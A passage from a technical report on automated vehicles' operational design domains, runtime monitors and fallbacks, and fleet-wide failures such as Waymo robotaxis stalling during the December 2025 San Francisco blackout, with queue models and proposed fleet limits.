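*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) as checking whether the conditions measured by a vehicle's sensors satisfy the ODD's specification. If the ODD allows up to 5 millimetres of rain an hour, the software compares the rain sensor's reading with that limit. Engineers can inspect and certify such a rule, but its result depends on how conditions are measured, and the same paper notes that measurement techniques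 remain largely unstandardised. Two taxis with different rain sensors could therefore get opposite results in the same storm.

Software can also forecast an exit. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) calculates the probability that a condition will leave its permitted range a few time steps ahead. The vehicle gives its driver a standard warning when this probability passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. A driverless taxi could instead, for example, stop taking passengers at 20 per cent and head for a parking place at 60 per cent. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* argues that a safety case is incomplete until the developer has ensured that the vehicle will not exit its ODD. Forecasting helps with rain and nightfall but is little use for sudden events such as a burst water main.

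Dario and colleagues detect unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images with a simple scoring rule that measures four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. For each property, they fit a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that exclude the most extreme ones, such as the outer 1 per cent. The detector flags a new image if any of the four values falls outside its limits. Thick fog, for instance, removes edges and colour, so the rule would probably flag a foggy street.

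A detector that checks only brightness, colour and edges would probably accept a picture of a road worker holding a stop sign, because those features of the picture are ordinary. Dario and colleagues call a change in appearance a covariate shift and a change in content a semantic shift. They consider semantic shifts harder to detect, because the detector has to interpret the scene. A more sophisticated detector might detect that a person is holding the sign. But if a city changes what drivers must do at a flashing amber light without changing the light itself, the images have exactly the same distribution before and after. Any score calculated from them does too, so no detector that examines only the images can find the change.

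**The model's own performance.** Signs that the model may be failing include low confidence, objects that appear and vanish between video frames, and unusual values inside the neural network. Dario and colleagues recorded the range of internal values when their model was right, and rejected detections whose values fell outside it. This kind of monitor can catch errors on familiar images, which the other two kinds of monitor would miss, but only after the model has processed the image.

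The team tested all three on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data, and the software made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images.

| Detector | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | 4.6% | 15.9% |
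| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's own performance | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The detectors complemented one another, but together they caught slightly less than half of the errors. They also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the software handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the detectors discard too much of the system's output for safety-critical use.

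The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset did not record the weather, so the ODD detector could check only the aircraft's position and angle. Adding artificial fog to the images did not change those measurements, so this detector could not register the fog. The detector for unfamiliar inputs caught 96 per cent of the errors in the thickest fog, but only by rejecting 95 per cent of all images. Under a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

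### Being outside the envelope and being wrong about the world

As Leahy and colleagues noted, leaving the envelope is different from having a wrong model of it, and this affects how the system should respond. A taxi that meets snow can use its planned fallback if its estimates of the kerb, the traffic and the road surface are still accurate. If the model is wrong, the fallback may rely on the same mistake. For example, if diesel has spilled on the road and the taxi still assumes normal grip, it will plan to stop before the junction but slide into it.

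The taxi can find such a mistake by comparing its predictions with results. If it expects its brakes to slow it by 4 metres per second every second and measures only 2, something in its model is wrong, even if the weather and the images look normal. The cause could be the road, the brakes or the speed sensor. Leahy and colleagues want software that identifies the causes of anomalies, taking extra actions if necessary. For example, a taxi might brake gently on an empty stretch of road and compare its wheel speeds with changes in its satellite position.

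Leahy and colleagues also point to **dynamic assurance cases** as a step towards systems that can reason about their own verification. An ordinary safety case is a document that engineers revise from time to time. A dynamic one holds requirements and their links to other information about the system, and can change while the system operates. In the earlier rain example, a taxi detected a pedestrian at 45 metres in light rain and needed 31.5 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. If the taxi now measures half the assumed grip, it needs 56 metres, and the claim that it can stop in time is no longer supported. At 30 kilometres an hour it needs only 22 metres, so the claim still holds at that speed and the taxi could slow down and carry on. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down and connected to a measurement.

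Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, quantify this sort of confidence for a self-parking car. They use a hazard analysis to find conditions that could make the car fail to detect a pedestrian, such as fog, poor light or high speed. They then turn the results into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how uncertain the object detector is. They measure that uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs vary.

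As the car drives, it feeds the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which recalculates the confidence in the detector. In a much simplified example, if the detector is reliable 98 per cent of the time in dry weather and 90 per cent in rain, and the estimated probability of rain is 75 per cent, the confidence is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.98, or 92 per cent.

The evidence for the method is thin. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran it in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather, and showed that the network produced a confidence value. They report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with an ordinary uncertainty estimate. Experts supply the initial probabilities, although simulation data can refine them. The team also used simulation data to learn more exact ODD limits, but some of the published rules conflict. In certain lighting conditions, a car travelling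 at 60 kilometres an hour in light rain is outside the ODD under one rule and inside it under another.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a far better detector than those in the runway experiment would produce mostly false alarms, because exits are rare. Suppose a taxi leaves its envelope once in 100,000 miles. Its monitor makes one check every mile, detects 99 per cent of exits, and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal miles. Over 100,000 miles, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. By Bayes' theorem,

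P(exit given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

so about 1 per cent of alarms are genuine.

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on what the taxi does after an alarm. A fleet of 300 taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would have 60 false alarms a day and a real exit from the envelope about every 40 hours. If a taxi stops in its lane for ten minutes after every alarm, false alarms block traffic for a total of ten hours a day. If a remote assistant spends 30 seconds on every alarm, the false ones take up half an hour of staff time a day. If the taxi slows from 30 miles an hour to 20 for a mile, its passengers lose one minute.

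A response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a real exit, multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real, exceeds the harm, including delay, that it would cause in a false alarm, multiplied by the probability that the alarm is false. If the alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, the harm prevented has to be about 100 times the harm caused. Slowing down passes this test easily in most places, but an abrupt stop on a freeway may not. The first response should therefore do little harm, be reversible, and give the taxi time to check again.

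A second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first. If the taxi waits for alarms on two consecutive miles, and false alarms are independent, it will still detect 98 per cent of lasting exits, with only one false alarm per million miles and about ten genuine alarms for each false one. But low sun that confuses a camera on one mile will often be there on the next. If half of all false alarms persist into the next mile, there will still be about 50 for each genuine one. A different type of sensor would be a better and quicker check than the same camera. At 30 miles an hour, waiting another mile takes two minutes, which is too long if the taxi is driving into floodwater.

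An alarm is more likely to be genuine when exits are common. If a blackout puts one mile in ten outside the envelope, about 99 per cent of this monitor's alarms will be genuine. A fleet that pools its alarms could therefore respond more strongly as they accumulate. The developer would first have to rule out a fault that affects every monitor, such as a bad software update, because that would also produce many alarms at once.

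### Responses from mild to severe

A taxi can escalate through four responses. The times below are rough, since they depend on the vehicle and the road.

| Response | Trigger | Action | Time needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | A sensor or brake weakens, or conditions approach a limit | Slow down, or avoid certain roads and manoeuvres | Seconds | The taxi is already somewhere that the new limits forbid |
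| Simple controller | The main software is about to pass the point where the simple controller could still keep the taxi safe | Apply a few verified rules, such as braking | Under a second to switch | Both controllers depend on the same false assumption |
| Request to a person | The taxi cannot work out how to continue | Staff give advice or approve a plan | Seconds to minutes | The connection fails, or staff are busy or mistaken |
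| Minimal risk condition | The trip cannot or should not continue | Drive to a suitable place and stop | Seconds in a lane, minutes to reach parking | The stopping place is dangerous or becomes so |

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which reviews recent work on these responses, concludes that engineers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working. Much of the difficulty arises when the vehicle still partly works.

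Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes that a vehicle narrow its ODD during operation to a restricted operational domain that matches the abilities it still has. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how the design works. Health monitors report on the vehicle's parts, a manager program uses the reports to set the current restrictions, and a supervisor program selects the operating mode. If the left radar fails, for instance, the manager might rule out lane changes to the left, and the vehicle could finish its trip by another route.

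Colwell implemented the scheme on a research vehicle as a proof of concept. According to *Supporting Safe Decision Making*, Colwell and colleagues left feeding the monitoring results into the driving algorithms for future work. That step matters because a restriction is useful only if the route planner and the steering software both apply it.

New limits can also make a taxi's current position unsafe. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres an hour, or 45 metres at 90 km/h, and to leave more in rain. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* examines the case where rain begins and the current gap is suddenly too short. The vehicle has to check whether it could still brake in time if the car ahead stopped hard, and how long it will take to restore a safe gap. Whether it keeps driving or stops depends on thresholds for both.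 If the safe gap rises from 45 metres to 60 and the taxi drops back at 2 metres a second, the gap is too short for 7.5 seconds.

Similarly, a sensor might fail while the taxi is on a freeway, so that it is no longer allowed to drive on freeways. The developer then has to define a limited form of driving that is acceptable for long enough to reach an exit. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) mentions a related proposal, "µ-ODDs", for infrequent conditions in which a vehicle operates with fewer capabilities, such as driving more slowly when it is freezing.

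Runtime assurance keeps a simple controller in reserve behind complex software that nobody can fully verify. The complex software normally drives while a monitor checks its commands. The simple controller takes over before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe. Engineers concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the simple controller.

If the simple controller can only brake, it has to take over while the nearest obstacle is still beyond the taxi's stopping distance, including the distance the taxi travels during the next check and the switch. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that distance is 28 metres. The safety proof assumes this deceleration. On a surface that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 52 metres, so if the controller takes over at 28 metres, the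 taxi will hit the obstacle even though the software did exactly what engineers verified. A sensor shared by both controllers creates the same weakness, because neither controller can respond to an obstacle that the sensor misses.

The simple controller can also cause one accident while preventing another. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe earlier simulations in which a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. Under their assumptions, they judged this fallback unsafe when another vehicle was following.

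Brettin and colleagues also identify a case that neither the software nor a remote driver can handle. A vehicle reaches a construction site that its software was not designed for, and a remote driver takes over. Halfway through the site, the connection fails. The remote driver can no longer control the vehicle, and the software is outside its ODD, so nobody has shown that it can stop safely there. They propose a separate system whose only purpose is to stop the vehicle, and would permit remote driving only in conditions where that system works. The safety argument would then not depend on a connection that never fails, which they think is almost impossible to guarantee. One of the team works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars, and so has an interest in a workable rule.

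An autonomous system that asks a person for help always needs another safe fallback while it waits for an answer. If remote assistance takes 30 seconds to respond, a taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in that time.

Kröger and Brettin examined what staff have to do once a vehicle has stopped. Staff must understand the situation inside and outside the vehicle, find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, approve or suggest a manoeuvre, and watch the vehicle rejoin traffic. They may be called on suddenly after hours with little to do, with incomplete data and several vehicles waiting. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, though fewer as staff gain experience. They also compiled nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to stop. These include long and short losses of the radio connection and failure of the traffic management system, any of which could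 leave the vehicle without human help when it is needed.

**The minimal risk condition.** If no milder response is adequate, the taxi has to end the trip and stop. Brettin and colleagues point out that the risk may still be unacceptable after it stops. They also argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop in a good place. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research which found that the timing and type of stop both affect safety after a fault.

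Kröger and Brettin discuss earlier work on judging these stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the position is, and how long someone takes to resolve them. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of total risk, so halving the time it takes to clear a stopped taxi reduces that risk as much as halving the number of false alarms.

### When stopping is the hazard

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping, the usual fallback, depends on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. The paper collects public reports of cases where they could not. In 2023, about ten driverless taxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over where they partly blocked the road, including on a ramp. In 2026, a driverless vehicle stopped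 near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered the vehicle away by hand.

Tandon and colleagues chose incidents in which something had gone wrong and did not count stops that caused no trouble. Their list therefore cannot show how often stopping is dangerous, but it does show that a stopped vehicle is not automatically safe.

Stopping in a live lane is safe only if approaching drivers notice the taxi and have room to avoid it. They may be able to on a quiet street, but not just beyond a bend on a freeway. A taxi stopped on a fire route may be in no danger itself while it blocks a fire engine that people elsewhere are waiting for. If water is rising, a stopping place that is safe when the taxi arrives may be deadly twenty minutes later.

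Rules for restarting can make the last case worse. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Under a literal reading, a taxi that stopped because of a flood could not move to higher ground while the water was still rising. Kröger and Brettin found little in regulations and standards about how a vehicle should leave a stop, and nothing about what should happen if the cause remains.

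A safe stopping place for a taxi depends on who may come up behind it, who else needs the space, how the place could change, and whether help can get there. The developer can store some of this information in advance by marking fire stations, tram tracks, freeway ramps and low-lying streets on the taxi's onboard map, so that it can avoid stopping there even without a connection. When information is missing, it is safer to assume that other people need the lane and that help will be slow, and to have the taxi creep to a better place if it can still detect its surroundings.

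Tandon and colleagues list a case in which a driverless vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. After a collision, a driverless taxi must not move towards the kerb until it has established that nobody is underneath, even if it is blocking a lane.

### Acting sensibly in situations nobody described

A list of stopping places will not cover every emergency. Marron and colleagues propose giving autonomous systems general rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" or "when sensing danger, get away". Separate definitions would specify what counts as danger and how each machine should respond. Told to slow down, a car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard can stop at once.

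Their main example is a 2011 video from Japan in which drivers met the tsunami, turned round and drove away. Some probably never saw the wave and just copied the drivers ahead. Marron and colleagues suggest that machines should also imitate others where appropriate. For instance, a car in an empty lane beside a long queue could infer that its lane is blocked and join the queue.

They also suggest that a machine accept help it did not request, such as a warning from a passer-by, and investigate what it does not recognise. A factory vehicle might nudge a large object to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. They would give an autonomous taxi responsibilities as well as goals, so that if it could not finish a trip, it would find its passenger another way to travel.

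Each of these rules can cause harm in the wrong situation. Imitation would have saved a car from the tsunami, but it could lead a taxi to follow a reckless driver into floodwater. Nudging an unknown object is reasonable in a factory yard but unacceptable on a street, where it might be a person under a blanket. Marron and colleagues proposed the rules as design principles and did not test them.

Verifying such behaviour is difficult because an ordinary test needs a situation and a correct response, and here the developer has neither. Leahy and colleagues say that when the designer and the system have only a minimal representation of the surroundings, defining "correct" is itself a challenge. One partial solution is a blind test, in which outsiders invent situations and keep them from the developer. If a taxi responds acceptably in all 60 situations of such a test, the rule of three gives an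 upper bound of 5 per cent on its failure rate. But this bound applies only to the sort of situation those outsiders would invent.

Another approach is to verify that the taxi's actions stay within set limits, whatever its reason for taking them. For example, a simple monitor could ensure that a taxi improvising in an unfamiliar situation never exceeds 20 kilometres an hour or mounts the pavement. This would limit the damage from a bad decision, but it could also block a good one, such as driving fast to escape a tsunami.

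*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) proposes systems that extend their own envelopes. When such a system detects something new, it goes to a safe state if necessary, searches an online catalogue for software that can handle the new conditions, and installs it. The new envelope is the union of the old one and the extension. Weyns and Andersson call parts of this architecture speculative, and they illustrate an envelope with a wireless sensor network, where a mistake might lose some data or drain a battery. In a taxi, new software could also change how the vehicle behaves in conditions it already handled. The union would then include situations that are no longer safe, so someone would have to retest the old envelope as well as test the extension before the taxi carried passengers.

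## Shocks that reach a whole fleet at once

Remote assistance that works for one taxi can fail when hundreds request it at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened the traffic signals in about a third of the city.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire caused the power cut, which affected about 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city, and mobile networks failed along with the traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

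Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a taxi also asks remote assistance to confirm that it should go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The slow answers added to the congestion.

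At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative declined to tell regulators how many vehicles had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its taxis had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, and the commission classes these as stops that need outside help. Waymo disputes that all of them needed help, and some had nothing to do with dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the taxi eventually drove on by itself. Staff or tow trucks had to collect the other 62, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both described the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis,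 but only 829 taxis were in the area.

The 7,000 crossings include any taxi that blocked a junction for ten minutes before driving on, so they are not a success rate. Even if each recorded stop had lasted only two minutes, the taxis would have been stopped for 53 hours in total.

Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo noticed no significant problems for the next five hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling taxis back because its own facilities had lost power. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and at 5.55 p.m. the company suspended the service and told its taxis to park or return to their depots. The filing does not explain the five-hour delay. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set just before 5 p.m.

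*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One taxi blocked firefighters at the burning substation, and another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third obstructed a fire engine in Chinatown. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5.46 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026).

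Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, calls to the fire department were 58 per cent above average. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the taxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff recorded only some of the incidents.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension prevents new trips, but taxis already on the road may still have to cross dark junctions to reach a parking place.

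### How a queue can stop a fleet

Such a backlog could form in a hypothetical fleet of 800 taxis, each of which sends 1.2 requests an hour while moving in a blackout. Staff can clear 600 requests an hour. If all the taxis kept moving, they would send 960 an hour, so a queue forms. But a waiting taxi sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 500 taxis are moving, since together they send 600 requests an hour. The other 300 stand still, and each waits half an hour, the time staff need to clear 300 requests.

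For N taxis that each send r requests an hour while moving, and staff who clear C requests an hour,

taxis waiting = N − C/r, when N × r is greater than C

If each taxi sent only 0.5 requests an hour, the staff would receive 400 an hour and nobody would wait long. Above 0.75 requests an hour per taxi, the queue grows, because the 800 taxis together send more than the 600 an hour that the staff can clear. At 1.2 requests an hour, about 135 taxis are waiting after half an hour and 210 after an hour.

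The developer can add staff, reduce how often the taxis request help, or take some of them off the road. The table compares a 25 per cent change in each.

| Change | Taxis waiting | Wait for each | Taxis moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 minutes | 500 |
| 25 per cent more staff | 175 | 14 minutes | 625 |
| 25 per cent fewer requests per taxi | 133 | 13 minutes | 667 |
| 25 per cent fewer taxis | 100 | 10 minutes | 500 |

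Removing taxis shortens the queue most, and it does not reduce service once the queue has settled, because these staff can keep only 500 taxis moving whether the fleet has 800 or 600. The rest stand in the road. Lowering the request rate helps passengers more because it keeps more taxis moving, and a cut to 0.5 an hour eliminates the queue. Eliminating it by staffing alone would take 60 per cent more people, who would have to be at work before the blackout or arrive within minutes.

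The model leaves out some factors that would lengthen the delays. Stalled taxis cause congestion, which leads to more requests for help from other taxis. Poor mobile coverage can also slow each answer. If every request took staff 50 per cent longer, they could clear only 400 an hour, and 467 taxis would wait for 70 minutes each.

It also explains why smaller power cuts may give no warning. If a local fault affects 400 of the taxis and the others need no help, staff receive 480 requests an hour and clear them all. If it affects 600 taxis, 100 of them are left waiting. A developer who had seen only the smaller fault would conclude that the procedure worked. Waymo said its own procedure had been effective "during smaller outages". In November, a month before the blackout, the company announced that its remote assistance had passed an audit against industry practice by TÜV Süd, a German inspection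 firm (The Tech Portal, *Waymo resumes service after citywide power outage causes suspensions in SF*, 2025). Passing such an audit does not show how many simultaneous requests the staff can handle.

Outsiders don't have the request rate they need to use the formula. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. But all seven American companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

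### Who should have prevented it

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. For instance, Waymo could have withdrawn its fleet sooner. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the taxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, wants remote assistance to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

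Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. It argued that its taxis had recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already found ways to prevent a repeat. SFMTA rejects novelty as an excuse, whether companies call such events "edge cases" or "novel challenges". San Francisco burned after the 1906 earthquake, and the city expects future disasters to disrupt power, communications and roads together.

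Waymo's changes suggest that the cause was partly software and partly management. By the end of January, a sudden increase in requests about dark signals would trigger an internal alert so that staff could respond sooner. Waymo could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its taxis more context and reduces their requests, lowering r in the formula. Both changes were ready within six weeks, which suggests that the technical work was manageable, although choosing the right repair is much easier after a failure than before one.

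Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer taxis, and some may have prevented a bad crossing. But a human check can also introduce an error. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo taxi illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. To judge the change, Waymo would need to compare how often taxis cross dark junctions safely with and without confirmation, and include the harm caused by taxis waiting for it.

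At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company analyses demand and can increase its supply of remote assistants to match. KQED reported that his colleague Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, could not tell the city's supervisors how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, so they could not judge how large a surge the staff could handle.

### Floods and storms in 2026

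On 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one of its taxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company tightened the weather limits on its taxis while it worked on further software safeguards.

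Few of those vehicles had encountered a flood, but the recall covered them all because of a fault in their software. If one taxi misjudges the depth of water, every taxi with the same software might make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgment is little evidence of how other drivers would do. The vehicles in a fleet can therefore fail together because they share a design, as well as because they operate in the same city.

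Waymo sent out a software update, but another taxi then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In May the company stopped its service in five southern cities over flood risk (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). It was still updating how its taxis detected flooded roads (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026).

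Tighter weather limits are a reasonable temporary measure because a company can apply them immediately. But they restrict driving based on rain, when the danger is standing water. Drains may block in moderate rain, and in San Francisco unusually high tides can flood streets with little or no rain, as Mayor Lurie warned in World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The York engineers' advice to monitor the effect instead of its cause applies here, but it is difficult to follow because the taxi has to estimate the water's depth.

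A storm on 18 November 2026 dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as it averages in the whole of November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but some taxis still stalled in flooded streets before the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. The mayor counted at least five, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said that her taxi stopped at a flooded junction and that staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

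A taxi in Texas had driven into the water, while some in San Francisco seemed either unable to drive through it or designed not to. TuttoTech suggests that Waymo had chosen to make its taxis stop in uncertain conditions. This is probably safer for the passenger, but a stopped taxi can block a junction.

Reducing the fleet also helps less in a flood than in a blackout. In the queue example, removing 300 of the 800 taxis eliminates the queue because staff can then keep up with requests. In a flood, taxis get stuck individually wherever they meet deep water. If 2% get stuck, a fleet of 800 has 16 stranded taxis and a fleet of 500 has 10. To keep any from getting stuck, the company must withdraw every taxi from at-risk streets before the water arrives.

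Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the next storm, citing forecasts of heavy rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The forecasts of rain and wind later improved, but the tides remained a risk. The pause inconvenienced passengers in Thanksgiving week, but the city was already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel, so each lost trip mattered less than usual.

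Waymo's responses have not improved steadily. It paused service on a warning in December 2025, but eleven months later it kept a reduced fleet running as a storm it had been following for hours arrived. The November pauses are better evidence that Waymo had learned to withdraw its taxis than that the taxis had become able to handle floods. Neither storm tests the changes Waymo made for dark traffic signals.

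### Which of these events were black swans

People knew about each type of event beforehand. What they underestimated was different in each case.

| Event | Evidence that the type was known | What was probably underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Waymo had a rule for dark signals, and its taxis had stalled in a power cut in Austin | How many taxis would need help together, and for how long |
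| Flooded roads in Texas and Georgia, spring 2026 | Waymo had already paused its service for a flood warning | How hard it is to recognise deep water, with the same weakness in thousands of taxis |
| Storm, November 2026 | Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet | How early the remaining taxis had to leave the streets |

The most serious omission in preparations for a blackout was probably that one power cut could cause several problems at once. The blackout increased requests to remote assistance, disabled mobile networks and cut power at Waymo's facilities. It also gave firefighters and ambulance crews more emergencies to reach on the streets that taxis were blocking. The scale of the blackout also mattered, since the same procedure had coped with smaller power cuts. Duration may have mattered too, since a drill that ended at 4 p.m. would have missed the surge.

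According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency in San Francisco on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Six months later, the hotline failed again in much the same way.

The blackout is therefore much closer to Paté-Cornell's perfect storm than to Taleb's black swan. It could still meet Aven's definition of a black swan if Waymo's analysts had considered such a surge and judged its probability negligible, but nobody outside the company can check what they believed. The distinction matters little to a regulator, because an outsider who asked how many taxis could wait for help at once would have found the problem.

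Crowds are easier to anticipate. The date of a holiday such as 4 July 2026 is known years ahead, so a company can plan routes, staff and fleet size for the congestion. San Francisco officials now use geofences, or boundaries on a digital map, to keep driverless taxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company magazine.

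### What a fleet-level envelope would have to state

During the blackout, each taxi could be inside its ODD, on a permitted street, at a junction it had a rule for, and correctly waiting for an answer. The failure is visible only in the number of taxis waiting at once. A fleet therefore needs its own limits as well as limits for each vehicle.

The most important limit is on the number of taxis that may operate in an area during a shared shock. This number must be no more than C/r, where r is the request rate during the shock, not on a normal day. C/r is 500 in the invented example, and a cautious developer would choose a lower number because requests arrive in bursts. The developer should lower the limit if staff are busy with another city, and should calculate it for a mobile network that is slower than usual.

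A developer can measure C without switching off any traffic signals by replaying recorded requests to its staff at 960 an hour for six hours and counting how many they clear. The request rate is harder to measure, but track tests at dark junctions and data from smaller power cuts would give a starting point. SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if asked, on the road. A tabletop exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but finding out whether those calls will be answered requires a test under load.

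The operating envelope also needs a rule for when to withdraw taxis. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. By then, about 200 taxis in the hypothetical fleet would be waiting for answers. If the rule were triggered once requests had exceeded answers for five minutes, only about 30 would be waiting. A harmless burst of requests would sometimes trigger it, so the first response could be to stop accepting passengers for a few minutes, which is easy to reverse.

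The envelope also has to specify where the taxis will go. If all 800 drive for ten minutes to a nearby parking place, each sending 1.2 requests an hour, they send 160 requests, which take the staff 16 minutes to clear. If they drive for half an hour to a depot, they send 480, which take 48 minutes. Parking nearby is therefore better during a blackout, provided there are enough places that do not obstruct fire engines or trams. Before a flood it may be worse, because the parked taxis could end up under water, so the plan has to depend on the type of shock.

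First responders need a phone line that still works when remote assistance is overloaded. A California law required companies, from July 2026, to let them reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The operating envelope would have to state how many simultaneous calls the company can answer within that time and how quickly it can then move a vehicle, since an ambulance may still be blocked after the call is answered.

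These limits have to change as the fleet grows. According to GSMinfo, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and more than 4,000 later in the year. If the invented fleet grew by a third without more staff or fewer requests per taxi, it would have 1,067 taxis. Every additional taxi would have to wait in a blackout, raising the number waiting from 300 to 567. SFMTA asks that companies update their emergency plans whenever they add vehicles or enter new areas, with requirements that increase with fleet size.

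The city would also need data to check that a company keeps to its limits. San Francisco knows how many stops there were on 20 December but not where or how long each one lasted, because Waymo treats those details as confidential. Location matters because one stop outside a fire station may be more serious than a hundred on quiet streets.

If several companies operate in the same city, each could stay within its own limit while their taxis together filled the parking places, overloaded the mobile network or blocked one another's routes. No company can limit the total alone, so a public body would have to divide the available road space and parking places among them before the power fails.

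## Social and environmental change after deployment

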